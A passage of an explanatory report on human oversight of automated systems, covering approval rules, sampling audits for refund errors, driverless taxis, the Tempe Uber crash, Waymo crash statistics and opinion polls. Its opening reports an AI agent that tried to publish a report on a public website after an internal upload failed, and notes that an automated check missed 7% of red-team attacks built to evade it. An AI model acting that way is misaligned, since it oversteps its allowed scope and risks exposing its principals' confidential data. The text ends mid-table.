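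The type of action doesn't always show how dangerous it is. Uploading a report to a company's private drive is routine, but uploading it to a public website could reveal secrets. In one incident at Anthropic, an AI agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but an automated check stopped it. A good approval rule therefore has to account for where information is going and whether a backup exists.

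Anthropic has encouraging but incomplete evidence that its automated check is safer than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The check also missed 7% of the attacks that an outside company, Apollo Research, had designed to get past it.

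### When small errors add up

The main objection to treating such decisions as low-risk is that a system can make millions of them. Suppose a rail company's software decides 10 million refund claims a year and wrongly refuses 10,000 passengers a refund of $40 each. Its error rate is only 0.1%, but those passengers lose $400,000 in total.

If a human review costs $2, reviewing every claim would cost $20 million, while reviewing only the refusals would cost $1 million. If reviewers caught half of the wrong refusals, passengers would recover $200,000, a fifth of the cost of reviewing the refusals. With ten times as many claims, the harm and the cost of review would both be ten times as large, and the decision rule would give the same result. A large number of decisions therefore doesn't by itself justify requiring a human.

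Sampling becomes more cost-effective as the number of decisions grows. Auditors could check 5,000 randomly chosen refusals for $10,000 and expect to find about 100 mistakes. They could then be fairly confident that between 1.6% and 2.4% of all refusals were wrong. If the company refused 5 million claims, a sample of the same size would give an estimate almost as precise.

Suppose 60 of the 100 mistakes happen because the software misreads tickets bought through one app. The company can correct the software, rerun all the affected claims and pay about 6,000 passengers without waiting for them to complain. Reviewers who each saw one such ticket every few days might correct some of the refusals without noticing the pattern.

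The other 4,000 passengers would need a way to appeal to a person. But if only 0.2% of them appealed, the rate alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, eight people would get their money back. The rail company, like an insurer, gains from wrong refusals, so a regulator, rather than the company, could choose the sample and make the company publish the results and repay everyone affected.

An average error rate can also hide the fact that some people suffer many small errors. If software often misreads an unusual surname, a woman with that name might lose a refund, a parcel and a job application in one month. Auditors would find this only if they checked whom the errors affected as well as how many there were.

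Sampling and appeals mostly correct errors after they have affected people, which is acceptable for a $40 refund because the company can pay it later with interest. At $2 per review, checking every refusal would be worthwhile if each mistake cost the passenger more than about $200, ignoring any mistakes the reviewer added. If similar software decided which households should lose electricity, a mistake in winter could easily do more harm than that, including deaths from cold that no later payment could remedy.

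## Driverless taxis and the people who watch them

Lifts lost their operators after machinery had taken over each of the operator's tasks. Driverless taxis are going through a similar change in a harder setting because, unlike a lift in its shaft, they share the road with cyclists, fire engines and drunk drivers. Taxi companies have therefore kept people involved, some in the car and others hundreds of miles away.

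### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
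| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Driverless taxis are at level 4, which means they can drive themselves under certain conditions, usually including mapped streets and reasonable weather. The level describes what a car is designed to do without help, so it doesn't show whether anyone is inside. A company may test a level 4 car for years with an employee at the wheel.

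A person can have one of three roles in automated driving. The first is the driver, who sits at the wheel, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system that people use in their own cars. The second is a monitor, who is employed to ride in the car, watch it and step in if it fails. A monitor in the driver's seat is called a *safety driver* and has a steering wheel and pedals, while one in the passenger seat may be able to do little more than stop the car. The third is a worker in an office who gives *remote assistance*, advising the car while its software keeps control of the driving.

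If a fire engine blocks half a street, a car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, can send its camera images and a question to a remote worker. The worker can confirm that the street is closed or suggest a way round, but can't steer or brake, and the car's software decides whether the suggestion is safe. In remote driving, by contrast, someone works the controls over a network. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) complain in *Rise of the machines* that US crash reports put the two in the same category.

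Neither arrangement is much use for emergency braking. If the images take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the worker takes 1.5 seconds to react and her command takes 0.2 seconds to return, a car at 30 mph travels about 25 metres before its brakes respond. The network accounts for only 0.4 of those 1.9 seconds, so a faster connection wouldn't solve the problem. A remote worker also doesn't normally watch a car until it sends a request for help, and a car that hasn't detected a child in the road won't send one about it. Remote assistance suits problems that the car has detected and that can safely wait.

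### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

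| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
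| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

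The system detected Herzberg early enough but never registered that she was steadily crossing the road, because it discarded the record of her earlier movements each time it changed its classification of her. Its design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision after that second without exceeding set braking limits, it would slow only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, strong braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to around 20 mph by the time it reached Herzberg. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the system didn't alert her when the one-second delay began.

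The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its standard system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation suggests the car would have been safer without Uber's additions.

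Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down rather than at the road, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Records showed that it was streaming a television programme, but she said she had been looking at the car's tablet, and her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the programme. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Research on vigilance suggests that people do this kind of uneventful monitoring badly.

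The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. A driver who noticed her 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, and braked 1.5 seconds later could have stopped about 20 metres short. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see considerably further than the camera.

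The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier. It had cameras on its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

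In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. She argued that such blame protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had working brakes, a clear duty to watch and probably enough time, so it was fair to hold her responsible. But it seems unfair that she was the only one prosecuted, because Uber gave her a job that people do badly, removed her colleague, switched off the backup brakes and seldom checked how she was doing.

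The Tempe crash also shows that having a person on board doesn't necessarily make a car safe. A law requiring a safety driver would have changed nothing, because the car had one. Her presence may even have made the car more dangerous, since Uber treated her as a substitute for automatic braking. Defenders of safety drivers can reasonably answer that the crash shows only that a badly supervised driver is not enough, since a camera that sounded an alarm whenever she looked away for more than two seconds might have saved Herzberg. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on after the crash, a change that would have helped whether or not anyone was watching.

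### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
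| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from approximate crash counts, with the human rates treated as exact. The last interval is wide because Waymo's figures imply only three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

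The comparison group is everyone driving on roads other than motorways in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, though. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car that is much safer than the average driver may have a smaller advantage over a careful one.

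The reductions vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes with pedestrians the numbers were 93 and 7, and for crashes with cyclists 65 and 9. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, which makes sense because a car has less control over being hit than over hitting something.

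Waymo's own researchers developed the method and wrote the main papers behind it. The papers passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations, but an independent check is still valuable. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

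Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction that Waymo found, using a different method. Waymo raised the human crash rate to include unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues left out minor Waymo crashes that nobody would normally report. The similar results are fairly strong evidence that differences in reporting don't explain Waymo's findings. The check isn't completely independent, since it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on companies' own crash reports. The researchers' judgements were also subjective, and their data stop at the end of 2024.

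Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did, but some other detailed results are too uncertain to support a conclusion. For example, the cars had crashes with cyclists about 19% more often than people did, but that figure comes from three crashes, and the true rate could be far below or far above the human one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal government. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

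In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. This helps lower the injury rate, but it can't explain the similar fall in crashes that set off airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Results from these cities may not apply elsewhere. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. An average can also hide a particular fault. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software to correct it. According to The Machine Record, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a crash rate wouldn't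 reveal the problem.

### Why fatal crashes take longer to measure

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in an injury crash about once every 670,000 miles and in a fatal crash about once every 45 million. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271 million miles would have had about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had three, the difference could still be luck, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

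If driverless cars had half as many fatal crashes as human drivers, a company would need to drive roughly 1.1 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it at the usual standard of evidence. Showing the same reduction in injury crashes would take only about 16 million miles. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by mid-2026 (Waymo, 2026). At that pace it would reach 1.1 billion in about four more years, or sooner if the fleet kept growing.

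For now, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which is reasonable because similar crashes cause both. It has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test whether the software makes the same fatal mistakes people make, but not whether it makes new ones.

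### What Tesla and Chinese companies disclose

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some Austin rides without that employee. When it started a service in the San Francisco area, it put employees in the driver's seat.

Using monitors is a sensible way to start, but it makes a safety record harder to interpret. If a car crashes once in a million miles with a monitor on board, that rate reflects the car and monitor together. If the monitor also prevented nine other crashes, the car would have crashed ten times as often without her. To judge whether it was ready to drive alone, outsiders would need to know how often monitors intervened and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

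American companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. They counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, but couldn't tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven. Companies can also ask the regulator to withhold their crash descriptions, as Tesla did throughout its first months in Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal reporting system.

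Guidelines from China's transport ministry in 2023 let fully automated taxis run without company staff on board if the city agrees, but require at least one remote safety worker for every three cars. An inspector can easily count these workers, but the ratio doesn't show how quickly they respond.

Baidu, which runs one of China's largest driverless services, said in late 2025 that its cars had averaged about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate per million miles is 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 counting only those in the Waymo. Baidu therefore looks better than Waymo if it counted airbags in any vehicle, and worse if it counted only those in its own cars. A public list of Chinese crashes, like the American one, would help to show which it counted, but the comparison would still be uncertain because the companies drive on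 different roads.

### Two failures with nobody at the wheel

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. The pedestrian was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet.

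A driver might not have prevented the first impact, because the pedestrian landed directly in front of the car. But almost any driver would have known they had just hit someone, and would have stayed still and got out to look. A monitor in the car with a stop button could probably have prevented the dragging too, if they reacted quickly. Remote staff had little chance, because the car moved those 20 feet within seconds. The Cruise crash is therefore better evidence for having someone on board than the Tempe crash is.

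It is also evidence for improving the software. Once engineers knew about the fault, they could program every car to stay put after hitting a person, whereas a monitor would have to react correctly each time. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the whole video. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. An employee on board could have told officials what happened, but requiring companies to hand over complete recordings would address concealment more directly.

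The second failure injured nobody but involved far more cars. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said its cars could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

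Suppose 30 remote workers support 800 driverless taxis and take one minute to answer each request, so they can handle 30 requests a minute. If each taxi normally asks for help once every two hours, the workers receive about seven requests a minute and are mostly idle. If each taxi then meets a dead traffic light every three minutes and asks about it, they receive 267 requests a minute and can answer only about one in nine.

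A driver in each car would have solved this problem easily, since people cross intersections with dead traffic lights all the time. But the cars were stuck partly because Waymo had involved a human in a decision that the software could often make alone. In response, the company planned to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which should help if the software is good enough at judging when to go. For other citywide emergencies, such as an earthquake, a company could keep extra staff on call or have the cars park before they block the streets.

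### Rules and proposals

California lets driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody from the company on board if the company has the right permits and a communication link to the car. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. It also requires that emergency officials be able to reach the company and order cars out of an area. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks.

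In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed a stricter rule that would require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle and a study of the effects before any commercial service began. That year, New York allowed Waymo to begin testing in New York City with a trained specialist at the wheel, as state law required. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services outside the city, but she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature.

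Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some journeys will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who may have to take over but can't be prosecuted for how it drives while it is driving itself. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing the vehicle. The law requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government planned to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then.

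The Teamsters, the American union that has campaigned hardest for human operators, argue that operators protect both safety and jobs. The number of jobs could be large. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. If each ride took half an hour of a driver's time, including the pickup, the rides would fill about 3,200 eight-hour shifts a day. A legislature may reasonably want to protect drivers' livelihoods, whether or not operators prevent crashes, but it could also do so with retraining or payments to drivers.

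The safety argument is weaker for a company with Waymo's record. At an average of 15 mph, a million miles takes about 67,000 hours, so paying operators $25 an hour would cost about $1.7 million. Waymo's cars average 0.67 injury crashes over that distance. Even if operators prevented all of them, the cost would be about $2.5 million per crash avoided, and most of these crashes cause only minor injuries. Operators couldn't prevent nearly that many, because other drivers cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. A crash could also injure the operator.

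This calculation doesn't apply to a company that hasn't shown how often its cars crash, and it leaves out the harm done by cars that block the road, which has been emergency services' main complaint. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief opposed expanding driverless taxi services because the cars had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. An operator on board could move a car immediately, while a firefighter may have to wait for someone on the phone. Even a short wait matters when a building is on fire, so this is a stronger reason for having an operator than ordinary crashes are. Letting firefighters move the cars themselves might be cheaper, but it would take time away from fighting the fire.

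Disabled riders differ in whether they want or need a person in the car. Many blind people welcome driverless taxis because human drivers sometimes refuse guide dogs, and because the cars let them travel without depending on a stranger. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need a person to lower a ramp and secure the chair. A safety operator whose job is to watch the road wouldn't necessarily do that, so a law meant to help wheelchair users would have to require assistance and suitable vehicles. A company could send an attendant to riders who ask for one and let the others travel alone.

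Companies reply that paying someone to sit in every car would remove the main financial reason for making it driverless, and that keeping the cars off the road would put more people in human-driven ones. The second claim is plausible, but the safety benefit is smaller per trip than per mile. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. If each mile with a passenger requires another without one, Waymo's rate becomes about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still about 64% below the human rate, which is the relevant comparison for a passenger who would otherwise drive her own car. A taxi trip that replaces a bus ride may not make the roads safer.

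## Public opinion of driverless cars since 2016

Most Americans don't believe driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in. The driverless car was chosen by 7%, and the car with a human driver by 65%.

Over the past decade, pollsters have measured fear of riding in driverless cars, willingness to ride in them, support for allowing them and expectations of how soon they will spread. These measures don't always change together. Since 2018, for example, Americans have become more likely to expect driverless cars soon, but they don't seem to have become less afraid of them.

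### Fear of riding

The longest American series comes from AAA, a motoring organisation, which has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Unsure | Afraid, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 79% |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
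| 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| 2021 | 54% | 14% | 32% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Three other figures (the shares of respondents who were unsure in 2016, afraid in 2020 and trusting in 2021) come from subtracting the published shares from 100%.

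The figure in the "afraid" column falls from 75%, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Study*, to 61%, but AAA changed its survey method partway through. It interviewed about 1,000 people by telephone in 2017 and again in 2019, then switched in January 2020 to a panel whose members mostly answer online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. The Hill's *Nearly 70 percent of motorists nervous about self-driving cars* dates the switch to 2021, which would make the 2020 drop look like a real change in opinion.

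The switch from telephone interviews to a form seems to have made it much easier to answer "unsure". In spring 2018, 7% of drivers were unsure, compared with 28% in 2020. Respondents in 2023 could say that they were afraid, were unsure or trusted the cars (Fisher, 2023, *Most Americans are afraid of fully self-driving vehicles*). People can tick "unsure" on a form as easily as any other answer, but on the telephone they may feel that the interviewer wants a definite one. Trust also fell from 20% in 2018 to 12% in 2020, although it would probably have risen if people had really become less afraid.

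Most of the apparent drop in fear disappears when people who were unsure are left out. Among those with an opinion, 78% to 80% were afraid in the three telephone surveys with full results, compared with 79% in 2021 and 2022. This adjustment assumes that unsure people would split the same way as everyone else if they had an opinion, which may be wrong. Still, it is a better guide than comparing the 71% who were afraid in 2019 with the 54% in The Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021).

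The low figure in late 2017 is harder to explain. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% of people were afraid early that year, and by December the share was 63%. In April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash, it was 73%, according to Fortune (2018). The crash may well have frightened people, but the increase mostly returned fear to its usual level, which was between 71% and 78% in all the other telephone surveys. Either opinion improved sharply and then worsened again within 16 months, or the December survey was unusual for some other reason. AAA (2019) largely assumed the second explanation, describing feelings as "mostly unchanged" over the years.

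The clearest real change in AAA's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% to 68%. AAA used the same kind of panel both times, and with samples of this size, a difference of more than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. The Autopian (2023) reports that trust fell from 15% to 9% over the same year. The crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco can't have caused these changes, because it happened seven months after AAA published the results in March 2023. Fear didn't rise after the crash either. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that the share was 66% in January 2024.

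In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents were afraid of driverless cars, 26% were unsure and 13% trusted them (*AAA*, My Central Oregon). The five-point fall in fear since 2024 could be chance, and 61% is still higher than in 2021 or 2022. AAA doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for 2026.

A separate series supports the view that people haven't become more comfortable. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) used a consistent set of questions every summer. Drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also increasingly preferred level 2 systems, which a driver has to supervise. The researchers included only drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. That group may have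 changed as more people heard about the technology, and those who joined it later may have been warier than those who were enthusiastic early on.

Another weakness of all these surveys is that respondents may not have the same car in mind. Carey reports that in 2024, four in ten drivers either thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or weren't sure, although nobody could. Someone who pictures a Tesla owner asleep on the motorway has good reason to be afraid, but that fear has little to do with a Waymo.

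In AAA's 2020 survey, 72% of people said they would feel safer if they could take control of the car themselves, 69% if it had a human backup driver, and only 47% if they knew it had passed rigorous tests. The car in Tempe had a backup driver but had not been adequately tested, so these preferences are a poor guide to what would prevent crashes. They do help explain why a law requiring a human in the car might be popular.

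### Expectations, ownership and confidence

Gallup asked Americans the same questions in 2018 and October 2025. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, gives the results:

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years | 19% | 31% |
| Would own or lease one | 19% | 19% |
| Would prefer a car they drive themselves | 75% | 73% |
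| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars | 28% | 19% |
| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers | 47% | 58% |

More people expect driverless cars soon, but the share who thought that roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%. People can expect a technology to spread without liking it. For example, someone who sees driverless taxis on the news every week has a reason to raise her estimate of how common they will be, even if the news may be about one blocking a fire engine.

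The ownership result is less relevant to taxis than it may seem. Someone who enjoys driving, or who keeps a child seat and a week's shopping in the car, might not want to own a driverless car but might still be happy to take one home from the airport.

Expectations about timing also depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In Gallup's poll, 31% expected driverless cars to be common within five years and another 34% within six to ten years, so nearly two-thirds expected this by about 2035. In YouGov's May poll, only 30% thought driverless cars were already widespread or would be by 2049. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in the seven months between the polls. "Widespread" may suggest more cars than "commonly used". YouGov also offered answers as distant as "2200 or later", which could make 2050 seem a moderate choice, and 26% of its respondents were unsure.

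People's forecasts are not very reliable either. In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% of drivers thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but with about two years to go, hardly any can.

The market research company JD Power combines several attitudes into a confidence index scored out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023, five points lower than in 2021 (JD Power, *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles*, 2023). It rose to 39 in 2024 (JD Power, *Mobility Confidence Index Study*, 2024) and was still 39 in 2026 (Pavlov, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, 2026).

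In the same two years, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (2026). Learning what full automation means evidently didn't make people much more confident on average.

But an index can stay flat while opinions of different vehicles move in opposite directions. JD Power's *U.S. Mobility Confidence Index (MCI) Study* covers personal cars, commercial vehicles, public transit and air taxis, so its overall score might not change if people became more comfortable with driverless trains and less comfortable with driverless cars, as the AAA Foundation found. Trust also depends on what the vehicle carries. Pavlov reports that 54% of Americans would trust a self-driving car to deliver their dinner, but only 31% would trust it with their child.

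### American opinion in 2026

The largest recent American poll on comfort comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports these answers on how comfortable they would be as a passenger:

- 7% extremely or very comfortable
- 16% somewhat comfortable
- 71% not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all"

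YouGov's May poll looks more favourable on willingness to ride. In that poll, 4% of respondents had already ridden in a driverless car and another 32% said they definitely or probably would want to, a total of 36%. In Pew's poll, 23% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one. The samples may differ, because YouGov draws its respondents from people who volunteered for its panel, but the questions differ too. A person might want to try a driverless car once without expecting to feel comfortable.

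Only 7% of respondents think a driverless car is the safer choice, so even most of those willing to ride in one don't think so. They may think the risk is small enough, or care more about other things. When YouGov asked about the advantages of a driverless taxi, 45% chose not having to tip, 34% chose not having to talk to anyone, and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

Estimates of how many people would refuse a ride vary less. In YouGov's poll, 55% said they probably or definitely would not want one. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents in AAA's 2025 survey would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Questions about refusal, fear and discomfort can give 55%, 61% and 71%, and a headline writer could report any of these as the share of Americans who reject driverless cars.

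YouGov found that 31% of Americans would support driverless taxis in their own city or town, 51% would oppose them and 18% were unsure. It also found that 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars. That doesn't show how many want a human on board, because more regulation could also mean stricter tests or compulsory crash reports. Pollsters haven't asked these questions for as long as AAA has asked about fear, so it's hard to tell whether support for allowing the cars has risen or fallen.

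Age divides Americans on driverless cars much more than politics does. In YouGov's poll, 55% of people aged 65 or over were not at all enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, compared with 22% of those under 30. Among Democrats, 31% were very worried about the use of these cars, compared with 35% of Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women were more worried than men, as they had been in AAA (2017), where 85% of women and 69% of men were afraid to ride in one.

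Opinion may have started to improve since the spring. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Broderick (October 2026) reported for Scripps News that Americans might be warming to self-driving cars. This would be new, since JD Power's index had shown no improvement by June. One poll isn't enough to establish it, and the next AAA and Gallup surveys will be better evidence because they can be compared with earlier ones.

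### Britain and other countries

Britons seem to be even warier than Americans. YouGov put the same questions about driverless taxis to 1,000 British adults and 1,002 American adults:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust driverless taxis not very much or not at all | 79% | 74% |
| Would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances | 59% | 53% |
| Would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience | 85% | 78% |

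The differences are probably real but small. Answers to the last question may also understate future demand in both countries, because more people might choose a driverless taxi if it cost a third less or arrived ten minutes sooner.

On 29 January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, and 20% said they should while 62% said they should not. If the cars were allowed, 23% said they would be willing to ride in one and 68% said they would be unwilling. Opposition looks stronger than in the United States, but the figures are not directly comparable because YouGov asked Americans about driverless taxis in their own town.

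A day later, The Harris Poll UK surveyed 1,000 British adults and reported the results under a more positive headline, *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them*. The report includes advice on how companies should promote the taxis. People can distrust a service and still expect to use it, so a poll that stresses distrust and one that stresses likely use may describe the same public, whose opinion surely didn't change in a day.

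In November 2026 YouGov published an international comparison, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people were the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car and that their greatest fear was job losses. Americans share this worry, which better crash figures would not address. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions.

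Surveys that companies pay for need more caution. The Chinese carmaker XPeng commissioned one of more than 5,000 people in six European countries. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*, which covers the survey, also reports that 63% of Spaniards and 34% of people in the UK would travel in an autonomous car. These figures can't all measure the same thing. If the six national samples were of equal size, Spain and the UK alone would bring the average to 16%, even if nobody in the other four countries would get in. Perhaps the 13% includes only people with no reservations, but readers couldn't tell that from the headline.

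The American and British results also do not show what people in China think of driverless cars. A fair comparison would require asking people in all three countries the same questions, with the same definition of a driverless car.

### How many people have ridden in one

In American surveys taken within eight months of one another, the share of respondents who said they had ridden in a driverless car ranged from 4% to 10%, even though this is a simple question of fact.

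| Survey | Date | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October 2025 | 10% |
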